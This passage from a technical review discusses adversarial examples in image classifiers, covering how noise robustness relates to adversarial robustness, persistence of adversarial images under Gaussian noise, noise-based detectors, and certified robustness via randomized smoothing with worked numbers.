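| Ordinary | 76.3% | 59.3% | 85.7% | 76.6% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 82.8% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 19.4% | 38.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.4 | 74.7% | 84.6% | 18.0% | 24.0% |

All three robust networks did much better than the ordinary one on shot noise, which resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, but much worse on fog and low contrast. Resistance to Gaussian noise is therefore poor evidence of resistance to corruption in general. A plausible reason for the worse results is that fog and low contrast make a picture's details faint, and the robust networks have learned to ignore faint variation.

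Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, tested common perturbations such as blur, Gaussian noise and rotation, and concluded that robustness to these is independent of adversarial robustness. This seems to contradict the link, but both findings can be right. The geometric argument of Ford and colleagues applies to Gaussian noise and does not cover rotation or contrast, and their own results go in opposite directions for different corruptions.

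The way researchers store noisy pictures can change the result. An ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57 percent of pictures correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. When Ford and colleagues used the benchmark's published files, which are JPEG-compressed, accuracy fell to 10 percent, although the compressed pictures look almost the same to a person. A low score on such files may therefore reflect the compression as much as the noise.

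### Where do the adversarial errors lie?

A picture can be close to the classifier's decision boundary and still be easy to classify, because the true boundary, where the correct answer changes, may be far away. Nobody can locate the true boundary for natural photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built an artificial task in which they could locate it.

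Each picture that Kindermans and Staats used shows one curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A set of numerical parameters determines each curve, and a program computes the correct answer. This let them estimate how far each curve is from the true boundary by changing the parameters until the answer changed. They measured this distance in the space of curve parameters because the true boundary is not defined for arbitrary pixel values.

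They trained a network on about 66 million 60-by-60-pixel pictures, and it classified 98.75 percent of test pictures correctly. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on difficult curves. 53 percent of the misclassified pictures were within the smallest distance they tested of the true boundary, compared with 6 percent of all pictures.

By contrast, an adversarial attack that changed the pixels by a Euclidean distance of 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86 percent. The attack succeeded on both easy and difficult curves, so the network's boundary passed close to nearly every picture, including many that were far from the true boundary. When the attack could change only the curve's parameters, and the program recalculated the right answer each time, accuracy never fell below 94.8 percent.

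Kindermans and Staats then trained the network on pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.08. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86 to 92.84 percent. Most of the remaining adversarial errors were close to the true boundary, and many looked ambiguous to a person.

They take this as evidence that ordinary adversarial examples lie outside the network's training data, and that adding noise extends the data to include them. This explanation is incomplete, because almost every noisy copy lies about 4.8 from its original, so the network hardly ever trains on a picture only 0.15 away. Training at a distance of 4.8 could still protect the region near the original if the boundary is nearly flat, as Ford and colleagues propose. With a flat boundary 0.15 away, the network would misclassify 3 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.08, so training on them would tend to push the boundary farther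 from the original.

Even after noise training, the attack caused far more errors than random noise of the same length. Kindermans and Staats attribute part of this difference to the isoperimetric inequality. The inequality covers only attacks on noisy copies, but their attack started from clean pictures, so the explanation again depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

The improvement was much larger than the one Ford and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The curve pictures had exact labels and the training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet's, which probably helped noise training. The benefit shrank slightly at higher resolution. At 120 by 120 pixels, an attack of length 0.30 makes the same average change per pixel as one of length 0.15 at the lower resolution, and it reduced the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52 percent. Kindermans and Staats do not expect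 the method to scale indefinitely.

### Does the relation hold for newer networks?

Sutton and colleagues report a result on two standard ImageNet networks that at first seems to contradict the link. They found a successful attack on 94 percent of pictures for ResNet-50 and 97 percent for VGG-19. They also repeated their test of random perturbations, using perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack. At least one random perturbation succeeded for only 2.5 percent of the vulnerable pictures with ResNet-50 and 1.4 percent with VGG-19.

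But noise of that length is far too short to cross a flat boundary regularly. On an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, noise must be about 167 times as long as the margin to cross a flat boundary 1 percent of the time, the error rate that Ford and colleagues used. The low success rates that Sutton and colleagues reported are therefore compatible with a flat boundary.

Nobody appears to have repeated Ford and colleagues' comparison on current architectures, so the direct evidence comes from five networks from 2019 or earlier. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that stronger noise in training tended to give more adversarial robustness. This is indirect support, because the paper does not compare each picture's errors under noise with the distance to its nearest adversarial example.

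Salvatore and colleagues tested a different geometric explanation on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They estimated the dimension of the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 percent confidence. For an ordinary network, this set had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of one class have about 10 to 20. They argue that such a set fills so much of the input space that every picture is close to it. Networks that were more robust to attack had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

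These results fit the half-space picture for ordinary networks, because a half-space also extends in every dimension. But a high dimension alone does not explain why adversarial examples are so close. In a simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues analyse, a random point is still at a distance of about 7 from a set that extends in every dimension, which is many times the length of a typical attack. They did not measure error rates under Gaussian noise, so their study cannot show which explanation predicts the distances better.

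*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares many recent image networks under Gaussian noise but does not test them against attacks. It finds that several design choices make networks more resistant to noise, including larger filters in the first layer and average pooling, which takes the mean of neighbouring values instead of their maximum. If the decision boundaries of these networks are nearly flat, the same choices should also move adversarial examples farther from the original images. Attacking the same networks would show whether they do.

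## Are adversarial examples less stable under noise than natural inputs?

The comparisons so far mostly added noise to natural inputs. One can also add noise to an adversarial example and count how often the classifier still predicts the wrong class. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015), an early attempt, made 125 adversarial images from 25 correctly classified photographs, added noise of various strengths to both sets, and recorded the share that kept or switched their class.

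Bell and colleagues make the same comparison using γ-persistence, the noise scale at which the share of an input's noisy copies classified the same way as the input first drops below γ. With γ = 0.7, they find that adversarial examples are usually less persistent than natural inputs, but not for every network.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used one MNIST picture of a 1 and a small fully connected network. An attack that takes many small gradient steps produced nine adversarial versions of the picture, one for each of the other digits. The network's prediction for the original stayed very stable as the noise grew. For all nine adversarial versions, the share of noisy copies that the network still put in the wrong class fell quickly, though at different rates. A larger test on the same network, with 1,800 adversarial and 1,800 natural pictures, gave a similar result.

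Bell and colleagues then trained 14 networks of different designs and attacked them with the optimisation method that Szegedy and colleagues had used. For each network they averaged the 0.7-persistence of 300 natural and 300 adversarial pictures. These are half of the results:

| Network | Test accuracy | Perturbation per pixel | Natural persistence | Adversarial persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
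| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 2 channels | 95.9% | 0.09 | 3.33 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 32 channels | 99.0% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.084 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.093 |

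Regularisation penalises large weights during training. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and more channels mean more filters. The third column gives the typical size of the adversarial perturbation per pixel, which is its length divided by √784 = 28. This is directly comparable with persistence, because noise of scale σ also has a typical size of σ per pixel.

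On the largest convolutional network, natural images are more than eight times as persistent as adversarial ones. Noise about as large as the adversarial perturbation changes the class of 30 percent of the adversarial copies. On the network with two hidden layers, natural images are only 1.3 times as persistent, and on the single-layer networks, adversarial examples are more persistent than natural images.

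### Why does the order reverse for simple networks?

Bell and colleagues explain the reversal by the size of the perturbations. Fooling a simple model takes such a large change that the altered picture is often more stable than a natural one. The average perturbation has length 7.8 for the strongly regularised single-layer network and 2.4 for the network with two hidden layers.

A single-layer network should have flat boundaries, and by the flat-boundary formula its 0.7-persistence is then at most 1.91 times the distance to the nearest boundary. An average persistence of 12.22 implies that the adversarial examples lie at least 6.4 from the nearest boundary on average. This suggests that the attack added most of the 7.8 perturbation length after the picture had changed class. A plausible reason is that the attack favours a confident wrong prediction as well as a short perturbation. Strong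 regularisation keeps the weights small, so the scores change slowly and the attack has to go further to reach the same confidence.

However, longer perturbations don't always produce more stable adversarial examples. The perturbations for the 512-channel network are slightly longer than those for the network with two hidden layers, but the adversarial examples are only a sixth as persistent. Bell and colleagues suggest that networks with more parameters have more curved boundaries. This may explain the difference between the simple and the convolutional networks, but among the convolutional networks, adversarial persistence rises from 0.027 with 2 channels to 0.093 with 512.

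The natural persistence of 3.33 for the smallest convolutional network is also unusually high. The other eight convolutional networks have values between 0.35 and 0.83. Noise at σ = 3.33 has a typical length of 93, more than three times the diagonal of the space of valid digits. Persistence has no upper limit, so a few pictures can dominate an average, and medians would have been a safer summary. For example, if one digit in ten had a persistence of 30 because the network predicts its class under heavy noise, and the rest had 0.35, the average would be 3.3.

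### Photographs

For ImageNet, Bell and colleagues tested two older networks, AlexNet (2012) and VGG16 (2014). They used six methods to attack photographs of goldfinches, targeting 28 randomly chosen classes, and measured the persistence of each successful adversarial image and its original. On VGG16, the average 0.7-persistence was 0.0146 for natural photographs and 0.0011 for adversarial ones, a ratio of 13. On AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049, a ratio of 3.

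All the original images come from the goldfinch class, so these averages may not hold for ImageNet as a whole. A network may respond to noise differently when it classifies buildings or furniture rather than small, brightly coloured birds.

The averages also depend on the attacks. The three most successful methods try to increase the network's error as much as possible within a set limit, rather than find the smallest perturbation. On VGG16, one of them made perturbations of 0.0238 per colour value, and its adversarial examples had a persistence of 0.0018. The other two made perturbations of 0.0181, and the persistence was 0.0012. Bell (2024) reports in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* that an optimisation attack on the same network needed an average of only 0.0107, but the ImageNet comparison did not include this attack. An attack that stopped as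 soon as the class changed would leave the picture almost on the boundary, where persistence is close to zero whatever the boundary's shape. Adversarial persistence therefore partly measures how far the attack went past the boundary.

### Are the ImageNet values in the right units?

The printed ImageNet values are hard to believe. For VGG16, noise at the natural persistence has a typical size of 0.0146 per colour value, while the average adversarial perturbation is 0.0154. If these values are right, random noise slightly smaller than the attack changes the class of 30 percent of noisy copies. But when Sutton and colleagues tested the closely related VGG-19, random noise rarely changed the class, even when it was up to ten times as large as a successful attack.

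Two other results suggest a mistake in the units. Bell and colleagues plot the classes of noisy copies of a goldfinch photograph for noise scales from 0 to 2. If the persistence were about 0.015, the classifier would stop reliably classifying the copies as a goldfinch within the first 1 percent of that range. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, chose σ = 0.1 for ResNet-101 on ImageNet because noise of that strength barely affected the network's predictions on real photographs.

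The persistence values are therefore probably on a different scale from the perturbations, and Bell's dissertation gives the same values. If someone divided them all by a constant, the ratios of 13 and 3 are still correct. But my guess is that they might instead be variances, the squares of the noise scales. The natural persistence would then be about 0.12 on both networks, which fits the result for ResNet-101, and the ratios would shrink to 3.6 for VGG16 and 1.8 for AlexNet. Natural photographs are more persistent under either reading, but how much more is uncertain.

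### What happens at the boundary?

Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to a version that VGG16 classified as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply around the point where the class changed and stayed low on the adversarial side. They conclude that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, since persistence would otherwise be about the same on both sides.

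Persistence drops at the boundary and doesn't recover on the adversarial side, which is evidence that the boundary is curved. Along a line through a flat boundary, persistence would fall to zero at the crossing and then rise again at the same rate, so the drop alone doesn't indicate curvature.

A curved boundary can produce this asymmetry even if it looks flat up close. In the earlier example of a spherical boundary with a radius of 1,000 in 3,072 dimensions, the natural input could lie outside the sphere and the adversarial example inside. Noise moves a copy of either input far sideways, and because the surface curves away, the copy tends to end up outside. For an input 0.5 outside the sphere, the stability probability never falls below 0.96, so its 0.7-persistence is infinite. For an input 0.5 inside, the persistence is only 0.42, compared with 0.95 for a flat boundary at the same distance.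 As an input moves inward from outside the sphere, its persistence stays infinite until it is about 0.045 from the surface, then drops sharply.

Direct measurements of curvature support this picture. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* estimated the average curvature of the boundary over all directions, which is what matters for random noise. Near natural images, the boundary tended to bulge towards the image, like the sphere seen from outside. Near adversarial examples it tended to curve the other way. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the sign of the average curvature was as expected for 97 and 94 percent of natural images, and for 96 and 93 percent of adversarial ones. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which sign is positive, but the two groups are clearly separate.)

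These adversarial examples came from an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation. When the researchers made the perturbations two or five times as long on an ImageNet network, the curvature became less useful for telling the groups apart, because curvature describes the boundary only near the image.

Adversarial examples might also be unstable because they lie closer to a boundary than natural inputs. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) checked this on a CIFAR-10 network in *The Odds are Odd*. The nearest boundary they could find was on average 0.37 away from adversarial examples and 0.27 away from natural pictures. If the boundaries were flat, the adversarial examples would be more stable, with a 0.7-persistence of about 0.71, compared with 0.52 for natural pictures. Closeness to the boundary therefore cannot explain why noise affected adversarial examples differently in their experiments.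 It could still explain part of the gap that Bell and colleagues found, because they used other networks and attacks and did not report this distance.

### The angle of the crossing

To understand the drop in persistence, Bell and colleagues measured the angle at which such lines cross the boundary. They located the crossing point by bisection and sampled 5,000 points extremely close to it. They attacked each one to get a partner in another class, then found a point on the boundary between the two. These boundary points cover a tiny patch of the boundary, and the direction in which the patch is thinnest is approximately perpendicular to the boundary.

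Lines between two natural test pictures crossed the decision boundary at a slant. Lines from a natural picture to an adversarial example were also slanted, but closer to perpendicular. Bell and colleagues suggest that slanted boundaries may be related to adversarial vulnerability, which partly motivates their method of training networks to align their gradients with the data. They also argue that high dimension cannot be the only cause of adversarial vulnerability.

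The angles are weak evidence for either claim. The shortest path to a boundary is perpendicular to it, so an efficient attack should cross more steeply than a line between two unrelated pictures. Slanted crossings are also normal in high dimensions. With 784 pixels, a random direction typically makes an angle of only 1 or 2 degrees with a flat boundary. A slant also doesn't explain why the persistence stays low after the crossing. If the boundary is flat, two points at equal distances on either side have the same persistence, whatever the angle of the line between them.

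### Can noise expose an adversarial input?

If adversarial examples respond to noise differently from natural inputs, one could use noise to detect them. Roth and colleagues designed such a test, based on the network's scores for each class. The log-odds of two classes are the difference between their scores, which is also the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax probabilities. The test works as follows:

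1. Find the class y that the network assigns to the input x. For every other class z, compute the log-odds d_z(x), the score of z minus the score of y.
2. Add noise to the input many times and average the change in the log-odds, d_z(x′) − d_z(x).
3. Subtract the average change for natural training pictures of class y, and divide by the standard deviation of that change. Use a separate average and standard deviation for each pair of classes.
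4. Compare the result with a threshold for that pair. The thresholds are set so that natural pictures rarely exceed them.
5. Flag the input as adversarial if any class z exceeds its threshold.
6. To correct the prediction, choose the class that exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog, and the score for "cat" is 4 points lower. Adding noise shrinks the gap to 1 point on average, so the log-odds of "cat" relative to "dog" rise by 3. If they rise by an average of 0.5 for natural pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised change is (3 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 5. This exceeds a threshold of 3, so the test flags the picture and suggests "cat" as the true class, even though the network may have classified nearly every noisy copy as a dog.

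The test relies on noise partly undoing the attack. An adversarial perturbation is fitted closely to one picture, and noise disturbs this fit, so the scores tend to move back towards the true class. Roth and colleagues found that when they added small or moderate noise, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class. But on average it never became the highest, so classifying the noisy picture does not usually give the right answer. When they plotted this probability on planes through the natural picture and the adversarial example, the adversarial example appeared to sit in a cone, with the true class around it. This agrees with the asymmetry that Bell and colleagues inferred from persistence.

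Roth and colleagues used several types and strengths of noise, including Gaussian noise, with 256 copies for each, and took a majority vote. They tested an attack that limits the change to each colour value to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. In the last two rows, the attacker knew about the test:

| Network | Attacker knows the test? | Natural pictures flagged | Adversarial examples flagged |
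|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | no | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | no | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | no | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | no | 0.3% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | yes | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | yes | 2.8% | 75.5% |

The test also worked fairly well against a different attack, which looks for a small Euclidean perturbation. On the 7-layer network, it detected 91.6 percent of these adversarial examples, with a false alarm rate of 4.8 percent. For the wide ResNet, a version of the correction step that uses a small trained classifier gave the right class for 92.7 percent of adversarial examples when the attacker did not know about the test, and 56.0 percent when the attacker did.

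In Roth and colleagues' own tests on the wide ResNet, the detector missed more than a quarter of attacks by an attacker who knew about the defence. These results do not support their claim that such an attacker cannot evade it. Even with the best rates, false alarms would be a problem if attacks were rare. If one ImageNet photograph in a thousand were adversarial, the test on ResNet-101 would raise about eight false alarms for every attack it caught.

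### Combining noise with gradient steps

Yu and colleagues combine stability under noise with distance to the boundary. Natural pictures normally have both high stability and a small margin, and Yu and colleagues expect an adversarial example to lack at least one of the two properties. Their detector therefore makes two kinds of measurement:

- It adds Gaussian noise and sums the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities of all classes. A large total suggests an adversarial input.
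- It attacks the input and counts the gradient steps required to change its class, both to a chosen class and to any other class. A large count also suggests an adversarial input, because natural pictures are normally close to a boundary.

The detector rejects the input if any measurement is above its threshold. The second part reverses the usual interpretation of the margin by treating an input that is hard to attack as suspicious.

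On ImageNet, with changes of up to 0.03 per colour value, the detector caught at least 97.6 percent of adversarial examples from attackers who did not know about it, with 5 percent false alarms. When Yu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1, which are often visible, it caught only 57 percent of the examples from the harder of two attacks. Against attackers who knew about the detector and had the same 0.1 limit, the lowest detection rate was 49 percent, with 20 percent false alarms. Flagging pictures at random would catch 20 percent at that false-alarm rate, so the measurements were still somewhat informative.

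The detector performed worse on CIFAR-10, and Yu and colleagues advise against using it where its assumptions fail. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise only up to about σ = 0.01, a tenth of what ResNet-101 tolerated on ImageNet, so natural images were not especially stable on it. The detector is also slow, taking about 5 seconds to check a natural ImageNet photograph. Nearly all of that time went to the gradient steps, and the noise measurement took less than a tenth of a second.

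### How do these tests differ from persistence?

Persistence depends only on which class the network returns for each noisy copy. Both detectors use the scores or probabilities that determine that class, so they can detect a change long before the prediction flips. The log-odds test also measures the direction of the change and compares it with what is normal for each pair of classes. It may therefore flag an input whose scores shift consistently towards a single class, but not one whose scores all shift a little under noise.

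The detectors also use noise scales chosen in advance, whereas finding the scale for persistence takes a lot of computation. But measuring persistence requires no training pictures for calibration and no access to the scores. A single persistence threshold would not work for every network, however. On the single-layer digit networks, a rule that flags low persistence would tend to flag natural pictures more often than adversarial ones.

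Bell and colleagues mention detection as a possible use of persistence but do not test it. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) tests stability by covering parts of a picture with a block instead of adding noise. It reports that a ResNet-18 network's predictions are less stable for adversarial examples than for clean pictures, and proposes using this difference for detection.

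### When adversarial examples are the stable ones

Yu and colleagues found that adversarial inputs can also be stable under Gaussian noise, so low stability is a feature of inputs produced by common attacks, not of all adversarial inputs.

Unusual stability under noise can even be a warning sign that an input is adversarial. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using adversarial pictures from a standard gradient-based attack. It measured how far random noise moved the model's internal representation of each picture. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255 per colour value, the representations of adversarial pictures moved less than those of clean ones. Only stronger noise moved them disproportionately far.

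The paper calls this "false stability". It concerns the internal representation rather than the predicted class, so it does not directly contradict the persistence results. A picture's representation could barely change under slight noise, and the picture could still lose its class at a lower noise scale than a natural picture. But a detector that used only slight noise and looked for instability would miss these adversarial pictures. The paper's proposed defence looks for stability instead. It applies a corrective perturbation when a picture is suspiciously stable and holds back when the picture responds normally to noise.

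## What does stability under noise prove, and about which classifier?

A stable prediction can have an adversarial example right beside it, so stability proves nothing about the worst perturbation of the base classifier f. It does prove something about a second classifier, built from f by a vote over noisy copies. For each input x, this smoothed classifier (g) returns the class that f gives most often to copies of x with Gaussian noise of scale σ:

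g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + σz) = c)

Here z is a list of n independent standard normal draws. The noise scale σ is part of the definition of g and is the same at every input, so each σ gives a different smoothed classifier.

The two classifiers can disagree. If f labels a picture "dog" but labels 60 percent of its noisy copies "cat", then g labels the picture "cat". The two classifiers must agree wherever the stability probability is above one half, because no other class can then be the most common label among the noisy copies.

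When an attacker changes x to x + δ, g takes a new vote over noisy copies of x + δ, so the attacker has to change the outcome of the vote. This is hard with a short δ because the distributions of noisy copies around x and x + δ overlap heavily. If δ has length σ, they share 62 percent of their probability, whatever the input dimension.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this overlap into an exact guarantee. Suppose f gives class c to a share of at least p of the noisy copies of x, and gives every other class to a share of at most q, where q is no larger than p. Then g returns c at every point closer to x than

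R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

This distance is the certified radius. With two classes, q is 1 − p, and since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

which is positive whenever p is above one half. The two-class form also works with many classes if one treats all the others as a single rival, but it can give a smaller radius. With p = 0.7, it certifies 0.52σ. If the runner-up has only 10 percent of the votes, the full formula certifies 0.90σ. With p = 0.4 and q = 0.2, the two-class form certifies nothing and the full formula certifies 0.29σ.

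The theorem holds for every base classifier, which matters because nobody knows which smoothness conditions large neural networks satisfy.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

The proof of the two-class form looks for the base classifier that would lose the vote soonest as the input moves.

1. Fix a perturbation δ. The only known fact about f is that it gives class c to a share p of the noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers with this property, find the one that gives c to the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ.
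2. At each point y, divide the density of the noise around x + δ by the density of the noise around x. This ratio is exp(δ·(y − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²). It depends only on how far y lies from x in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance.
3. Let S be the half-space of points with the lowest ratios, cut off so that exactly a share p of the noisy copies of x land in it. Its flat boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
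4. Take any other region A that also contains at least a share p of the noisy copies of x. Compared with S, it adds some points and leaves out others, and the added points carry at least as much of the probability around x as the omitted ones. Every added point has a higher ratio than every omitted point, so the added points also carry at least as much of the probability around x + δ. A therefore contains at least as many noisy copies of x + δ as S does.
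5. The worst case is therefore a classifier that returns c on S and another class elsewhere. The point x + δ is closer to the flat boundary by ‖δ‖, so the share of its noisy copies in S is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
6. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

Step 4 is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions a sample came from. For a runner-up class, the same argument gives the largest share it could reach, Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ). The leader's smallest share and the runner-up's largest share are equal when ‖δ‖ = R.

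Suppose a classifier assigns class c to 99 percent of an input's noisy copies at σ = 0.1. In the worst case, that share falls to 91 percent when the input moves by 0.1, to 63 percent at 0.2 and to 50 percent at 0.23.

The isoperimetric inequality that Ford and colleagues used also gives 0.23, but as an upper limit on the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error of f. The certificate's 0.23 is a lower limit on the distance from the original picture to any point where g changes its class.

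Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified without knowing more about f than the shares p and q. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same shares for which g changes its class.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof that limits how fast the vote can change. If p(x) is the share of noisy copies of x classified as c, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ, meaning that it changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. It starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and reaches zero when the share is one half, so the input has to move at least σΦ⁻¹(p) before c can lose its majority. The paper also shows that the share itself changes by at most about 0.8 for each σ of movement, but this bound alone is much weaker because it would never certify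 more than 0.63σ, even for a unanimous vote.

Earlier guarantees gave smaller radii. Lecuyer and colleagues proved one using differential privacy, a theory of how much a published result can reveal about one person's data, and trained the first certifiably robust ImageNet classifier. Li and colleagues then used information theory to obtain a larger radius. When the leading class gets 80 percent of the votes and the runner-up gets 20 percent, the certified radius is 0.24σ under Lecuyer's formula, 0.67σ under Li's, and 0.84σ under the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

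### From stability to a certified radius

By the theorem, if an input is (γ, σ)-stable in Bell and colleagues' sense and γ is above one half, the smoothed classifier with noise scale σ keeps the class f(x) everywhere within σΦ⁻¹(γ) of the input. This radius is 0.52σ for γ = 0.7, 1.28σ for γ = 0.9 and 2.33σ for γ = 0.99.

At the persistence scale σ*, the certified radius is σ*Φ⁻¹(γ). If the base classifier's boundary is flat, σ* is r/Φ⁻¹(γ), so the certified radius equals the true margin r for every choice of γ. In this case the certificate also applies to f, because smoothing does not change a two-class linear classifier. More than half of the noisy copies always fall on the input's side of the boundary.

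For other shapes, the certified radius of g can be much smaller or much larger than the margin of f. The input at the centre of a ball of its own class, with radius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions, has a 0.7-persistence of 0.009, so the certified radius at that noise scale is only 0.0047. The smoothed classifier keeps its class up to a distance of about 0.06, and the base classifier up to 0.5. For the narrow cone of another class, with its tip 0.5 from the input, the stability probability stays above 0.7 at every noise scale. With σ = 10, the certified radius is therefore at least 5.2, although f changes its class just beyond 0.5.

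Persistence can certify many inputs at once if the smoothed classifier g uses a fixed noise scale σ. Every input whose γ-persistence is at least σ is (γ, σ)-stable, so g has a certified radius of at least σΦ⁻¹(γ) there. This holds because the definition of persistence requires stability at every smaller noise scale. Without that requirement, a large persistence would not imply stability at the σ that g uses.

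### What remains unproved

The base classifier f can have an adversarial example arbitrarily close to an input with a large certified radius. Suppose f labels everything "cat" except a ball of radius 0.001, centred 0.002 from a CIFAR-10 picture, that it labels "dog". Noisy copies of the picture almost never land in this ball, so the smoothed classifier g labels everything "cat" and the certified radius can be as large as the sampling allows. But an attacker can change f's label by moving the picture just over 0.001. The certificate therefore gives no guarantee for a model deployed without the vote over noisy copies.

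A small certified radius is equally weak evidence that g is fragile. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier f that returns one class in a flat strip and another class on both sides of it. If the input lies in the middle of the strip and the strip extends 0.61σ in each direction, 46 percent of noisy copies get the strip's class. The smoothed classifier g returns the other class everywhere, so no perturbation can change its prediction. The theorem still certifies a radius of only 0.1σ, because a base classifier that splits the space with a single flat boundary could produce the same vote shares, and g's boundary would then be 0.1σ from the input. In this example, f and g also disagree at the input.

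The certificate does not show that the class is correct either. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) certify adversarial inputs to obtain a radius within which the smoothed classifier keeps returning the wrong class. They use this radius to measure the strength of an attack. The persistence results for handwritten digits can be read the same way. On the largest convolutional network that Bell and colleagues tested, adversarial examples had an average 0.7-persistence of 0.093, which corresponds to an average certified radius of 0.049 for the wrong class.

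### Computing a certificate

Nobody can calculate the exact vote shares for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, returns either a class and a radius, or no answer. The sample sizes below are their usual ones.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner of the vote.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get this class.
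3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound for the class's true share p. The bound may exceed the true share with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound).
5. Otherwise abstain.

The second sample has to be new because a class that wins in one sample probably did so partly by chance, so its share there tends to be too high. The procedure uses the two-class formula. Cohen and colleagues found that this weakens the guarantee only slightly, because most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up.

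Suppose 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the guessed class. The lower bound is 0.989, so the certified radius is 2.29σ instead of the 2.33σ that the observed share of 0.99 would give. The reduction is larger with fewer copies. If 700 of 1,000 copies get the guessed class, the lower bound is about 0.65 and the radius is about 0.40σ instead of 0.52σ. A persistence value from bisection is therefore not a certificate until one draws a new sample at the chosen noise scale and computes such a bound.

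The failure probability α refers to the random draws. With α = 0.001, the procedure returns a radius that is too large at most once in a thousand runs on average. Whenever the lower bound is valid, g keeps its class for every perturbation shorter than R, not just for 99.9 percent of them.

Predicting with the smoothed classifier also requires sampling, but it takes fewer noisy copies than certifying does. A second procedure, PREDICT, classifies the copies and returns the most common class only if it is clearly ahead of the runner-up. Otherwise it abstains. Its chance of returning a class other than g(x) is again at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12 percent of pictures with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, while certifying a picture took 110 seconds.

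An attacker may also be able to make PREDICT abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than R cannot change the winner, but it may bring the vote too close to a tie for PREDICT to return a class. Cohen and colleagues point out that one could certify a smaller radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. For example, by the same argument as in the proof, the winner's share stays above 60 percent within a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − 0.25).

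### The cap set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that the true share is 1. If all N copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/N), so the certified radius is at most σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). For α = 0.001, this gives:

| Number of copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The cap applies even to a classifier that returns the same class for every input, whose true radius is infinite. Beyond a certain point, extra copies barely raise the cap, because Φ⁻¹ rises very slowly as the share approaches 1. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ needs roughly 10⁵ copies, but their formula gives about 218,000.

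In practice, certifying a larger radius therefore means using more noise. With 100,000 noisy copies, the largest possible radius is 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1. But more noise hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes on the noisy copies and g becomes less accurate.

### The 2019 results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy ImageNet images and certified 500 test images at each noise scale. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images for which CERTIFY returns the correct class and a radius at least that large. At radius 0, it is the ordinary accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

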